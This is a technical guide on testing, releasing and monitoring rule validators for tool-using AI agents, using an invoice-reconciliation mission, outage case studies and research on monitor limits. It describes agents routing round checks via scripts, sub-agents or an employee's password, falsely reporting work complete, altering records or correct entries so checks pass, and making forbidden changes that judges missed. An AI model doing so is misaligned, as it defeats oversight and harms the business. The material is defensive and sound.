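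Mutation testing would be unlikely to reveal the gap in AWS Labs' budget function, because the usual mutations change existing code and don't add missing rules. It would quickly show that no test runs the code that accepts checkpoint intervals, since the tests would still pass after any change to that code.

Writing a test to kill a mutant can also uncover odd behaviour in the original code. AWS Labs' decision function stops a mission when the iteration number is at least the cap. A mutant that changes "at least" to "more than" allows one extra iteration, and a test with a cap of 1 kills it. But the function applies the cap before it checks whether the mission has succeeded, so a mission with a cap of 1 always ends as "terminate", even if its only iteration met every criterion. AWS Labs chose this order so that operators can tell when a mission used up its budget. A program that counts only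 "complete" missions as successes would miss those that succeeded on their last allowed iteration.

### Comparing the validator with a reference

Differential testing runs two implementations of the same rules on the same inputs and looks for different results. The tester doesn't need to know the right result for each input in advance, so a computer can try a great many inputs.

An organisation may already have two implementations, one in its authorization server and one in its accounting system. Comparing their results on JSON with duplicate fields would show whether one program keeps the first value and the other keeps the last. But a comparison can't reveal a mistake that both programs share. If both teams read "under $500" as a maximum of 500.00, both programs will wrongly accept 500.00, and the comparison will show no difference.

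For schema libraries, the JSON Schema project maintains a public test suite. Each entry has a schema, some values and the correct answer for each value. In simplified form, the test for unanchored patterns mentioned earlier looks like this:

```json
{
  "schema": { "pattern": "a+" },
  "tests": [ { "data": "xxaayy", "valid": true } ]
}
```

The suite keeps tests of optional behaviour separate, so a library can pass every required test and still accept "end of the quarter" as a date. A related tool, Bowtie, runs the suite on many libraries and reports which tests each one fails. A team should look up the results for its version of JSON Schema, as a library may support some versions better than others. The team should also run its own mission schema and test documents through the library, since the public suite can't detect a mistake in the team's schema.

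Cedar's developers test the Rust version against the Lean version mentioned earlier, which is a formal model of the language. A test program generates random rules, data and requests, runs them through both versions, and reports any difference. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that the developers fixed four bugs in the rule validator while working on the proofs, and found another 21 in various parts of Cedar through differential and property-based testing.

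Proofs and random tests find different kinds of mistakes. If the rule validator's design has a flaw, the model and the Rust code may both contain it and agree on every test, but an attempt to prove the model correct will fail. A mistake only in the Rust code doesn't affect the proof, so a test is needed to find it. The number of bugs found by either method doesn't indicate how many remain.

### Agenra's proved core

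Cedar's proofs cover a model, and only testing checks that the Rust program matches it. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) instead run the proved code itself. By default, compiled Lean code checks each tool call before a Python program invokes the tool, and the proofs apply to the functions in that code.

An Agenra policy lists permissions, each with a quota for how many times the agent may use it. Each call counts against the first matching permission with quota left. The user's list and the application's list must both permit the call, and each has its own counters. Agenra deducts the use from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails.

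As with the $1,000 total, using quotas this way makes the effects of changes hard to predict. In one example, an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The first permission in the list allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either object.

| Requests | Original permissions: B, then A | Widened permissions: A or B, then A |
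|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | both permitted | B refused |
| Delete A twice | second deletion refused | both permitted |

After the change, deleting A uses up the wider permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The change blocks a legitimate task and permits a forbidden one. Choosing permissions more cleverly can't always prevent this. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, a request for A must use one of them before it's clear whether the agent will request B or C next.

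Shivakumar and colleagues prove that a policy change keeps every previously permitted sequence of calls if it only raises quotas, adds permissions at the end of a list or reorders permissions that can never match the same call. For some other changes, Python code generates a possible matching between the old and new counters, and Lean checks that, at each step, the new policy permits every call the old one does. If the check fails, the result is inconclusive, because the change may still be harmless.

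The evaluation resembles mutation testing applied to policies. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy revisions, of which 21 preserved all the workflows and 30 broke at least one. The checks certified all 21 and none of the 30, and replaying each lost workflow confirmed that it no longer worked. If the assumptions hold, the proof already rules out certifying a revision that breaks a workflow. The 21 certifications are more informative, because a strict check could easily have rejected many of the harmless revisions. The success rate might be lower on revisions from real projects, since the researchers wrote these themselves, but the checks also certified a real quota increase from an open-source agent application.

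A change can preserve every old workflow and still be unsafe. For example, if an agent is allowed to send a report to Alice once, raising the quota to two keeps every old workflow but also lets the agent send the report twice. Agenra needs a separate analysis to find forbidden sequences that a change would allow.

A missing rule is a problem even when the core has been proved correct. The core correctly enforced every version of the policy for this task, but the original version let the agent send Alice any text labelled public, even text unrelated to the report. Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes the report's private fields. An agent could still run that tool on an attacker's document and send the result, until another rule specified which data the tool may receive.

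The proofs also rely on parts that Lean doesn't check. Python code translates the policy, passes arguments to Lean and invokes the tools, so an error there could make Lean check a different call from the one that runs. The proofs assume that the Lean compiler works correctly, tools do only what their declarations state, human reviewers judge requests well, and calls don't overlap. A tool that lets the agent run arbitrary Python code in the same process could defeat the separation between the agent and the policy.

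### Testing every route to a tool

A validator can pass all these tests and still offer no protection against calls that never reach it. Integration tests check for this by running the connected system, preferably with a copy of the ledger that contains no real money.

A simple test replaces the validator with one that refuses everything. The tester then tries to use every tool by every available route and checks the ledger afterwards. If it contains a new entry, that entry got there without the validator's permission. For the invoice mission, the tests should include these routes:

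| Route | What the tester tries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tool call | Post an adjustment of $320 |
| Another tool with the same effect | Import a file that contains the adjustment |
| Script | Call the posting tool from a script the agent has written |
| Sub-agent | Have a sub-agent post the adjustment |
| Retry | Repeat the call after a lost connection |
| Direct connection | Log in to the ledger with credentials from the agent's machine |

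The test program can take its list of tools from the system's own registry and fail if any tool has no test. If somebody adds `refunds.issue` without a test, that failure blocks the release. The registry won't list a database password left on the machine, so a person still has to look for unregistered routes like this.

The tester should then put the real validator back. A $320 request must produce exactly one entry of $320, and a $740 request must produce none. The tester should check the entries as well as the reply, because a badly connected system could post the adjustment and then report a refusal.

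AWS Labs' orchestrator needs separate tests for at least two kinds of proposed step: those that contain a list of tool calls and those that contain a script. For a script, the validation function passes the mission's permitted tools to the code that inspects the script. For a list, the function checks that the list isn't empty but doesn't compare the tool names with the permitted ones, though a later component may. The integration test should therefore propose a tool that the mission doesn't permit, once in a list and once in a script, and check that the tool never runs.

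Replacing components with test versions can hide a missing check. AWS Labs designed its engine so that testers can substitute their own dispatcher, the component that invokes the tools. This makes the engine easy to test, but if the production dispatcher is supposed to refuse forbidden tools, a test that uses a substitute can't check whether it does. At least one test has to use the real dispatcher with harmless versions of the tools.

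Saved missions are another route to test, since the shared validators should check them again when the orchestrator reloads them. The engine's main file loads the session through a storage component and doesn't import the validation module with its other modules, so the check probably has to happen elsewhere. A tester can save a valid mission, edit the file to add an unregistered tool or set both caps to −1, and ask the engine for the next iteration.

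## Releasing mission changes and handling validator failures

Suppose a company runs the invoice mission in forty branches, each with its own copy of the mission document. In November, the controller decides to raise the limit from $500 to $750 and to confine the agents to three suppliers whose invoices cause most of the discrepancies. The edit is short:

```diff
-  "adjust_below_usd": 500,
+  "adjust_below_usd": 750,
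+  "suppliers": ["acme", "corvid", "dunmore"],
```

An error in these lines would affect every branch, and an error in the code for the new `suppliers` field could stop the validator altogether. The team can catch most such errors by releasing the change in stages.

### Review, tests and replay

The reviewer needs to know which calls will get a different result, and the edited lines don't show this directly. A few examples do:

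| Adjustment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $320, Acme | permit | permit |
| $600, Acme | refuse | permit |
| $320, Brandt | permit | refuse |
| $600, Brandt | refuse | refuse |

The change is an expansion because it newly permits the $600 adjustment for Acme, so it needs approval even though the agents lose most of their suppliers. A solver that compares the two versions can find examples of newly permitted and newly refused calls for the reviewer. The team could also release the supplier list and the higher limit separately, which makes each easier to review and undo.

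The change then goes through a release gate, a program that blocks it until the schema check, the comparison with the $1,000 ceiling and the unit tests have all passed. The new field needs its own tests, including one with a supplier that isn't on the list.

Next, the team can replay recorded calls. The enforcement point has kept last quarter's calls and decisions, so a program can run the same calls through the new mission and list those whose result changes. For 6,000 recorded calls, the list might look like this:

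| Change in the decision | Calls | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to permit | 31 | Adjustments of $500 to $749.99 for the three suppliers |
| Permit to refuse | 164 | Other suppliers |
| Permit to refuse | 17 | Acme, which some branches entered in the ledger as "ACME Ltd." |

The controller wanted the first 195 changes. The other 17 would be wrongful refusals, and the unit tests missed them because the tests' author wrote "acme" in both the mission and the test invoices.

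A replay has to use the invoice data, the mission's state and the date as they were at the time of each call. The 31 calls may also understate how often agents would use the higher limit, because agents working under the old limit may have stopped requesting adjustments over $500 after a few refusals.

### Logging decisions without enforcing them

In shadow mode, the validator applies the new rules to live calls and logs the results while the old rules stay in force. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that intercepts agents' tool calls at a gateway and checks them against Cedar rules. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, a team can set one rule or the whole engine to log only. The service counts "decision flips", the calls whose outcome would have changed if a logged rule had been enforced. If the count stays at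 zero, AWS considers it safe to enforce the rule without blocking current traffic.

A count of zero flips can mislead when one rule is meant to replace another. Suppose the team wants to lower the limit from $500 to $300 and adds a rule in log-only mode that permits adjustments under $300. The service compares each logged rule with the rules already in force. Because the old rule still permits everything under $500, the service counts no flips. When the team enforces the new rule and deletes the old one, the gateway starts refusing adjustments of $300 or more. To get a useful count, the team should add a log-only rule that forbids adjustments of $300 or more.

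The service also evaluates each logged rule separately. If the team logs the higher limit and the supplier restriction as two rules, a $600 adjustment for Brandt counts as newly permitted under the higher limit, even though the two rules together would block it. The team can avoid this by enforcing the supplier restriction first.

A new rule takes effect immediately unless its author selects log-only mode. AWS's sample command for creating a rule in that mode also sets the validation mode to `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, a setting that a team probably shouldn't copy into its own release process.

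*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a shadow phase for software that monitored an agent in production. One of its rules treated repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content. On the first day, it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers fixed the rule that day. Otherwise, it would have raised the same false alarm daily. The software then ran for 26 days without flagging anything, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one day in nine, at 95% confidence. Those 26 days also provide no evidence that it would catch a real fabrication.

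The shadow period should include the busiest or most unusual days, such as the end of a month. Limits on totals also need checking against what the agent has already done. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's software and several vendors' language models, where a new limit counts usage from earlier in the current period. If a mission has already posted $6,000 of adjustments when somebody adds a $5,000 budget, a validator that works this way will refuse the next posting.

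*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends that a team introducing a validator first log calls, then compare the validator's decisions with existing practice. The team next enforces rules for well-understood actions while people review the ambiguous ones, and extends enforcement once it understands the effects.

### Rolling out and rolling back

The new mission can start in one branch, move to five and then reach all forty. The team should wait for a set number of calls at each stage. If a fault affects one call in 200 and a branch makes 50 calls a day, the first day has only a 22% chance of revealing the fault. After 600 calls, the chance is 95%. One branch takes twelve days to make 600 calls, while five branches take less than three.

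Cloudflare had two global outages in late 2025. The first began when a data file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it, according to the company's account as quoted by Willison (2025). In response, Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in steps, monitors the network's health and automatically reverts harmful changes. A system for releasing mission changes could similarly restore the old version if refusals suddenly double.

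Restoring the old invoice mission would itself be an expansion, because the agents could again adjust Brandt's invoices. The controller should therefore approve the rollback when approving the release. Otherwise the team has to find an approver during an outage.

Agents that already hold tokens may keep working under the new mission until their tokens expire, and the adjustments they have posted stay in the ledger. If the log records the mission version for each posting, the team can find every adjustment of $500 or more from the trial and ask a person to review it.

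### When schema, validator and missions change at different times

Forty branches won't all update at once, so old and new versions have to work together for a while. The result depends on which part changes first.

| Mission document | Enforcement code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without `suppliers` | Old | Works as before |
| Without `suppliers` | New | Works as before, if the field is optional |
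| With `suppliers` | Old | Refuses every call because it doesn't recognise the limit |
| With `suppliers` | New | Applies the supplier limit |

The safe order is to update the enforcement code everywhere, then the schema, and only then issue missions that use the new field. A rollback reverses this order. If a branch restores the old code while its new mission is still in force, its agent can't do anything.

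Each mission document should include its schema version so that the validator doesn't apply new requirements to missions approved earlier. If version 2 makes `suppliers` compulsory and the validator applies that version to every mission, all the old missions will fail the next time the software loads them. The company can drop support for version 1 after the last of those missions expires on 31 December.

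Changing the code can also alter what a running mission permits, even when the mission document stays the same. If a programmer changes the test for `adjust_below_usd` from "less than" to "at most", every agent can post an adjustment equal to its limit. No hash changes and nobody receives an approval request. An inclusive limit should have a new name, such as `adjust_up_to_usd`, and the old name should keep its meaning.

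If the finance department reduces its ceiling from $1,000 to $400 in November, existing missions still permit adjustments of up to $500. The company can revoke and reissue them, or have the action check apply the lower of the mission's limit and the new ceiling. The second option takes effect sooner and needs no new approval, because it only narrows what the agents may do.

### Declare-Do-Audit in Policy Cards

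Mavračić proposes a three-part cycle for releasing and checking Policy Cards. In the *Declare* phase, a validator checks the card, and a registry such as Git stores its version, hash, thresholds and approved exceptions. Any change creates a new version that needs new approval. In the *Do* phase, the system applies the rules and logs its decisions. In the *Audit* phase, the validator replays logged events after each release and compares them with the card. External auditors can replay older events too.

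Under the banking card, an audit would measure whether more than 1% of payment attempts over 30 days end in a violation of the policy. A bank with 10,000 attempts could have 100 violations and still meet the target. Three events trigger an immediate review however rare they are: a transfer without an identity check, a transfer to a sanctioned party, and an override without approval from two people.

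The card requires the bank to keep logs for 90 days. That would be too short for the invoice mission, which runs from 15 October to 31 December. If an auditor started work on 1 February, the October logs would already be gone.

A breach of one of the three critical rules also triggers the card's "backout plan" for undoing a release. But the abridged schema only requires the change-management section to be an object, so it accepts an empty one. The full schema may be stricter, but either way a release gate should require a backout plan and test it.

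Mavračić hasn't measured the cycle in deployment. The paper includes example cards and proposes stress tests, but gives no figures for failed releases, wrongful refusals or violations found in audits.

### CrowdStrike's July 2024 outage

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The outage didn't involve an AI agent. The update contained detection rules rather than program code and had passed a validator.

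CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The company's Falcon sensor, a program that monitors a computer for attacks, compares activity on the machine with rules that arrive as data files. In February, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm for five months because the test rules and the first live ones had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. On 19 July, one of two new rules tested that field for something specific. CrowdStrike's Content Validator checked the file against the definition, which specified 21 inputs, and passed it. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed. Because part of the sensor runs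 in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

Several safeguards could have prevented this. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of rule with a single rule designed to match everything, but didn't run later rules through the sensor's own interpreter before release. It also didn't release such files in stages.

Within days, CrowdStrike added a check to the sensor that stops it from reading past the end of the list, and a check to its build tools that compares the number of inputs. It also corrected the sensor's inputs and changed the validator. It now tests every new rule, and its tests use a specific value in every field. It releases new rules to a small group of computers first and allows time to look for crashes and false alarms before the next stage. Customers also have more control over when they receive updates.

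### Google Cloud's June 2025 outage

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the software that checks whether each incoming request is authorised and within its quota. This outage also did not involve an AI agent. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's full report.

On 29 May, Google added code for new quota checks and released it region by region. No problem appeared, because the code ran only on a certain kind of policy data that no region had yet. The code couldn't handle blank fields. It also lacked a feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn it on for a few internal projects first.

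At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. In a preliminary report, Google (2025) attributed the bad data to an automated quota update and said the outage lasted three hours.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned off the faulty path everywhere within 40. They could do this quickly because the developers had built in a "red button". But in the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they needed. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's first public notice took about an hour because the outage had also disabled its status page.

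Google promised to spread policy data gradually, to put changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to add random, increasing delays between restarts. It also promised to separate Service Control's functions so that if one check fails, the service can still process requests.

### Rule data can stop a validator

The lesson for missions is to release rule data as carefully as code. In both outages, new data triggered faulty code that was already in place. The same could happen in the forty branches. If the company installs the new enforcement code before any mission uses `suppliers`, the code can run for weeks without error. If somebody then issues a mission in which `suppliers` is `null`, the Python test `invoice.supplier in suppliers` raises an error on the next call, and the enforcement point crashes if nothing catches it.

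The schema should reject that document, but CrowdStrike also had a validator checking data before it reached the sensor, and the bad data got through. A better release test loads each new mission into the actual enforcement code and makes calls that use every field. Each stage of the rollout should include a mission with the new field. Otherwise the rollout won't exercise the code that handles it, just as Google's regional rollout didn't exercise the code that later failed.

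On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filtering service disrupted Google's Gemini models for 1 hour and 58 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). An agent that relied on one of these models could have stopped working even if its own validator was working correctly. Google restored the earlier configuration and promised mandatory validation checkpoints in its release process.

### Failing open or failing closed

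When the enforcement point can't get a decision, failing closed (rejecting the waiting call) protects the ledger. If it let calls through instead, an agent posting once every two seconds could make 1,800 unchecked postings in an hour, and an attacker who knew how to crash the validator could turn off every limit at once.

Failing open keeps work going. If forty branches depend on one validator, failing closed lets a single fault stop work across the company, even for harmless calls. During the stoppage, staff under pressure may also give an agent a direct password to the ledger and forget to remove it afterwards. Google chose to fail open for Service Control after a faulty quota check blocked legitimate requests worldwide. This makes sense for quotas, because a customer who exceeds one for an hour mostly uses extra capacity. But an hour without the $500 limit could cost the company money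 it never gets back.

The choice can therefore depend on how easily somebody could undo each action.

| Action | During an outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Continue for a short time | It changes nothing in the ledger |
| Post an adjustment | Wait | A second entry can cancel it, but a report may already include it |
| Pay a supplier | Wait | The supplier may not return the money |
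| Send an email outside the company | Wait | The recipient may already have read it |

Reads are safe only while outgoing messages wait, so that the agent can't send out what it reads.

A read doesn't have to go entirely unchecked either. The enforcement point can keep a copy of the last valid mission and use it for a limited time. This function uses the `decide` function from the action check:

```python
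READS = {"invoices.read"}

def during_outage(call, saved, invoice, now):
    if (call.action in READS and saved is not None
            and now - saved.confirmed_at <= timedelta(minutes=15)):
        return decide(call, saved.mission, invoice, now.date())
    return "hold", "mission service unavailable"
```

`confirmed_at` is the last time the authorization server confirmed that the mission was active. If the controller revokes the mission during the outage, the agent can keep reading invoices for at most 15 minutes after that confirmation. If `decide` itself crashes, the caller must catch the error and hold the call.

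Cloudflare calls the use of an old configuration "fail stale" and tries it before choosing between failing open and failing closed. If its bot detection has no usable old configuration, it fails open so that customers' websites stay available. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* also keeps its last good rules when an update fails, but if its first set of rules doesn't compile, it doesn't serve requests.

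Once the service recovers, the enforcement point should check held calls against the current mission and release them at random intervals, so that forty branches don't overload the service as Google's restarts did.

Waiting can also do harm. A late payment may incur a penalty, and a robot that stops mid-movement may drop what it is carrying. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot control system that fails closed by default, and acknowledges that this could cause failures in time-critical work. The company therefore needs a manual route for urgent payments, with credentials the agent can't use. Cloudflare created backup access for 18 key services because its engineers relied on Cloudflare's own network to repair that network. In April 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare employees practised using the backup access.

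### What to measure

Five measures show whether the validator works in daily use.

| Measure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | Review refused calls and count those the mission should have allowed |
| Missed violations | Audit a random sample of permitted calls |
| Decision latency | Record the median and the slowest 1%, and count timeouts |
| Age of the policy in force | Have each enforcement point report its version and when it last confirmed it |
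| Calls that bypassed the check | Match every ledger entry with a recorded permit |

Wrongful refusals can look rare or common, depending on the denominator. Suppose the validator refuses 20 of 1,000 calls, 12 of them wrongly, and every permitted call was legitimate. Then 60% of refusals were wrong, but only 1.2% of legitimate calls were refused. The first figure helps the people who maintain the rules, while the second measures how often agents lose time.

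Calls that go to a person for review need to be counted separately. *VeriWeave Govern* recommends tracking unnecessary reviews, waiting times and reviewer workload, because an overloaded team may approve calls without reading them or bypass the validator.

Missed violations don't appear in the refusal log, so somebody has to examine calls that the validator permitted. If an auditor checks 300 of these at random and finds no violations, the true rate of violations among permitted calls is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. Tests with known violations can measure the validator's miss rate more directly. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the monitoring software missed 38.7% of violations overall and 75.2% of those that involved a person nearby.

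An enforcement point that falls back on old rules can appear healthy for weeks because it still responds to every call. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* therefore reports both the version of the rules an administrator saved and the version it enforces. For the invoice mission, an alarm could sound if the two differ for more than a few minutes outside a planned rollout.

To find calls that bypassed the validator, a nightly program can compare the agents' ledger entries with the recorded permits and report any entry that has no permit or shares one with another entry. It should use the ledger's login records to identify the agents' entries, including any made under an employee's login from an agent's machine. Otherwise, it would miss entries that an agent made with an employee's password.

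## What a passed check does not show

Suppose the mission document passes the schema check and fits within the ceiling, the validator passes its tests and has no missing checks, every ledger entry has a matching permit, and the total of the adjustments is within budget. In January the controller may still find that the agent corrected the wrong quarter's invoices, charged a repair to the travel account and left a third of the discrepancies untouched.

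### A valid document with the wrong authority

In a company whose financial year begins in April, the third quarter runs from October to December. If a model takes "Q3" to mean July to September, it can still produce a mission document that is well formed, fits within the ceiling and has correct hashes. Every later check will then confine the agent to the wrong invoices. Progent has the same weakness because its guarantee depends on the first policy.

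McGuinness argues that turning intent into authority is a semantic problem. A browser can check a website's address against a list to decide whether to trust it, but no comparable list gives the exact functions and records that "reconcile Q3 invoices" covers, so each organisation has to work this out for itself. In the mission draft, McGuinness suggests that an industry could agree on a registry of common tasks, with an authority template for each. A template could specify whether "reconcile" includes posting adjustments, but someone would still have to supply the company's own quarter dates.

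One response is to approve the work in stages. The agent first gets permission only to read invoices and returns a list of proposed corrections. The controller has a good chance of noticing that they are all from the summer before anything in the ledger changes. A second approval then covers the postings, but the agent has to wait for it.

Another reply is to work out what the rules imply and compare that with what people wanted. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that uses the theorem prover Lean for this. Its benchmark policy has 24 rules and many lists of permitted items and exemptions, so mistakes are hard to spot by reading. An engineer states a property that should always hold. A language model then tries to prove that no sequence of permitted actions can break the property, or proposes a sequence that might. Lean checks the proof and rejects it if it is invalid. The paper gives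 seven such properties for the benchmark policy.

For the invoice mission, one property could be that the agent never adjusts an invoice from outside the third quarter. This method could reveal the gap in the authority in the mission draft's example that lets the agent adjust a May invoice. But somebody has to think of the property first, and if they wrongly believe that the third quarter starts in July, Lean will accept a proof about the wrong months.

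### A permitted action with another purpose

The agent posts $300 for a laptop repair to the travel account. The action, amount and invoice date are within the mission, so the validator permits the call. The mission draft lists catching this kind of error among its non-goals. The draft only requires an action to match the approved authority and limits, and nothing verifies that the action advances the task. McGuinness adds that even the separate runtime layer isn't meant to check the agent's stated reasoning against the task.

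The best response is to turn more of the purpose into facts that a rule can test. For example, the company can list the accounts allowed for each supplier's invoices, so that a repair firm's invoices never reach the travel account. This works less well for a supplier that sells both office furniture and computers, because the right account depends on what the company bought. For these suppliers, the agent could post to a holding account and leave an accountant to move the entry.

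Some misuse doesn't show in any single run. Suppose the agent also emails suppliers to propose payment dates. It is allowed to use the terms on the invoice, and it can see the company's bank balance, but the balance must not influence the date. The agent proposes 5 November when the balance is high and 28 November for the same invoice when the balance is low. Either date would be acceptable by itself, but a supplier who knows the pattern can tell when the company is short of cash.

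*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor that checks one run at a time can't detect this kind of violation without false alarms, whatever model or rule it uses. Each run complies when considered alone, so a monitor that never flags a compliant run can't flag either of them.

The company can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every email to a supplier once the agent has read the balance. Alternatively, a tester could compare runs by giving the agent the same invoice on two copies of the system that differ only in the bank balance. But a language model's output can vary even when its input doesn't, so different dates in one pair of runs prove little. The tester needs many runs and gets a statistical answer.

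### False facts

When the validator looks up an invoice's issue date in the accounting system, it can catch a date the agent invented, but not a mistake in the record. If a clerk enters 3 July for an invoice dated 3 June, the validator finds the July date and permits an adjustment that the controller didn't want.

The risk is greater if the agent can change the record. For example, if the mission also lets it correct invoice details, it can change the date from June to July and then post the adjustment, and both calls pass. This can happen without an attack, because the model may mistake the June date for a typing error.

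In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) presents a theory of checks for tool-using agents. Its strict guarantees explicitly assume that the validator receives true information about the facts its rules use. A developer should therefore list every such fact and everyone who can change it, and prevent the agent from changing any of those facts. For important facts, the validator can also compare two sources, such as the invoice and the purchase order, but this helps only if nobody copied one from the other.

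### Effects outside the checked tools

A permitted call can also start something that the validator never checks. Suppose the agent posts an adjustment that increases what the company owes a supplier by $400. That night, the accounting system automatically pays every outstanding balance, including the extra $400, although the agent never requested a payment and the mission didn't permit one.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a similar difficulty with a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep inside the system. For the invoice mission, someone who knows the accounting system has to trace what each posting triggers. The company can then hold any payment that results from an agent's posting until a person reviews it.

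That review won't cover a payment that the agent persuades an employee to make, because the agent's only tool call may be a permitted email.

### Staying within bounds and failing the task

Every action check would pass even if the agent read 300 invoices, posted nothing and reported that the reconciliation was complete. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, distinguishes the safety of each action, which most existing systems check, from the safety of the whole task. It concludes that no current system reliably ensures both at scale.

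The company can check the outcome separately. When the agent reports that it has finished, a program can count the invoices that still don't match the ledger. A count of zero is useful evidence, but the agent can reach zero by changing correct ledger entries to match incorrect invoices, so an accountant should also look at a random sample of the adjustments.

It would be better if the validator could make the agent finish the work properly, but there is a general reason why it can't.

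### Schneider's result

Schneider studied monitors that follow one run of a program and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and many operating-system controls work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens.

In the proof, the monitor receives the steps of only one run, so the policy must judge each run separately. The monitor has no information about future steps, so it can't allow a violation that a later step might repair. It also has to stop a bad run after a finite number of steps, so every bad run must have already violated the policy by some step.

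"Never post an adjustment of $500 or more" meets these conditions, because a run violates it at the first such posting. "Eventually reconcile every invoice" doesn't, because the agent could still finish however much time it has wasted, so the run has never definitely failed. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the work stayed unfinished.

Schneider's example is a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything else until it has served the customer. But the provider can stop, and the monitor can't make it continue.

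A deadline such as "reconcile every invoice by 31 December" gives the mission a definite moment of failure, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider uses a similar time limit to show that monitors can't enforce some safety properties. Software can still warn the controller on 20 December that 90 invoices remain, while a person has time to reconcile them.

### Later monitors and their costs

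In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and work out which policies the monitor can then enforce. This matters when an agent works alongside people. If the validator controls the agent's postings but not the payments that employees make, it can't enforce a ban on paying disputed invoices. At most it can refuse an earlier step, such as a posting that marks the invoice as ready to pay. Some of those refusals will be unnecessary, because the employee might not have paid.

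Other monitors, called edit automata, can hold an action back and release it later. Ray considers the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, and proves that a check made before each irreversible action can't enforce it without interfering with compliant runs, even if the check can replace one action with another. The equivalent rule in the invoice mission is that the agent must send the controller a notice after each posting. If the agent never sends the notice, it is too late to refuse the posting.

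An edit automaton can hold the posting until the agent sends the notice, and then release both. Until then, the agent has to work without a real reply from the ledger, and other people see an outdated balance. The method also fails if the notice must include the ledger entry number, because that number doesn't exist until the posting goes through.

It is often easier to reverse the order and require the notice first. "Never post without an earlier notice" is a safety property, so an ordinary validator can enforce it with a record of past notices. But the controller will sometimes be notified of a posting that then fails.

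Policies with more complicated records are also harder to analyse. Ray proves that no program can always decide whether a policy forbids anything if the policy can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether they have reached zero. A program can always decide this for a narrower class of policies, though it may take a long time. That class includes spending caps for each recipient and bans on sending after access has been revoked. One condition is that the counters only go up, so a developer who lets cancelled adjustments restore the budget may lose the guarantee of a decision.

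### How far evaluators disagree

A team has to recognise these failures before it can tell how often they happen. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared ways of recognising them on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which an agent serves simulated customers and changes a database under a written policy. Im ran 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks with two agent models and four arrangements of safeguards, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

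Four evaluators scored every episode:

- Native scoring compared the final database and the required actions with the benchmark's answer key.
- A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged the transcript without the answer key or the policy.
- The same model judged the transcript with the policy document.
- A "boundary evaluator" compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

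The model that judged without the policy gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes when run twice, but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed. The boundary evaluator agreed with native scoring on 76.1% of episodes and with the judge on 78.2%.

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict, then settled their disagreements. They confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had changed the database when the policy required it to refuse. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's rules, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode.

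Im then gave the full transcripts to three models, with and without the policy. The table also includes the two evaluators that don't use a model.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
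| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document hardly affected the two older models, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it marked most of the correct episodes as failures. A judge's pass rate therefore depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

The boundary evaluator's perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the 11 cases are defined as episodes in which the agent made a change the task didn't call for, which is exactly what this evaluator detects. The evaluator also takes one fact from the answer key, whether the task calls for a change. A company would have to specify this for each type of request before using the method.

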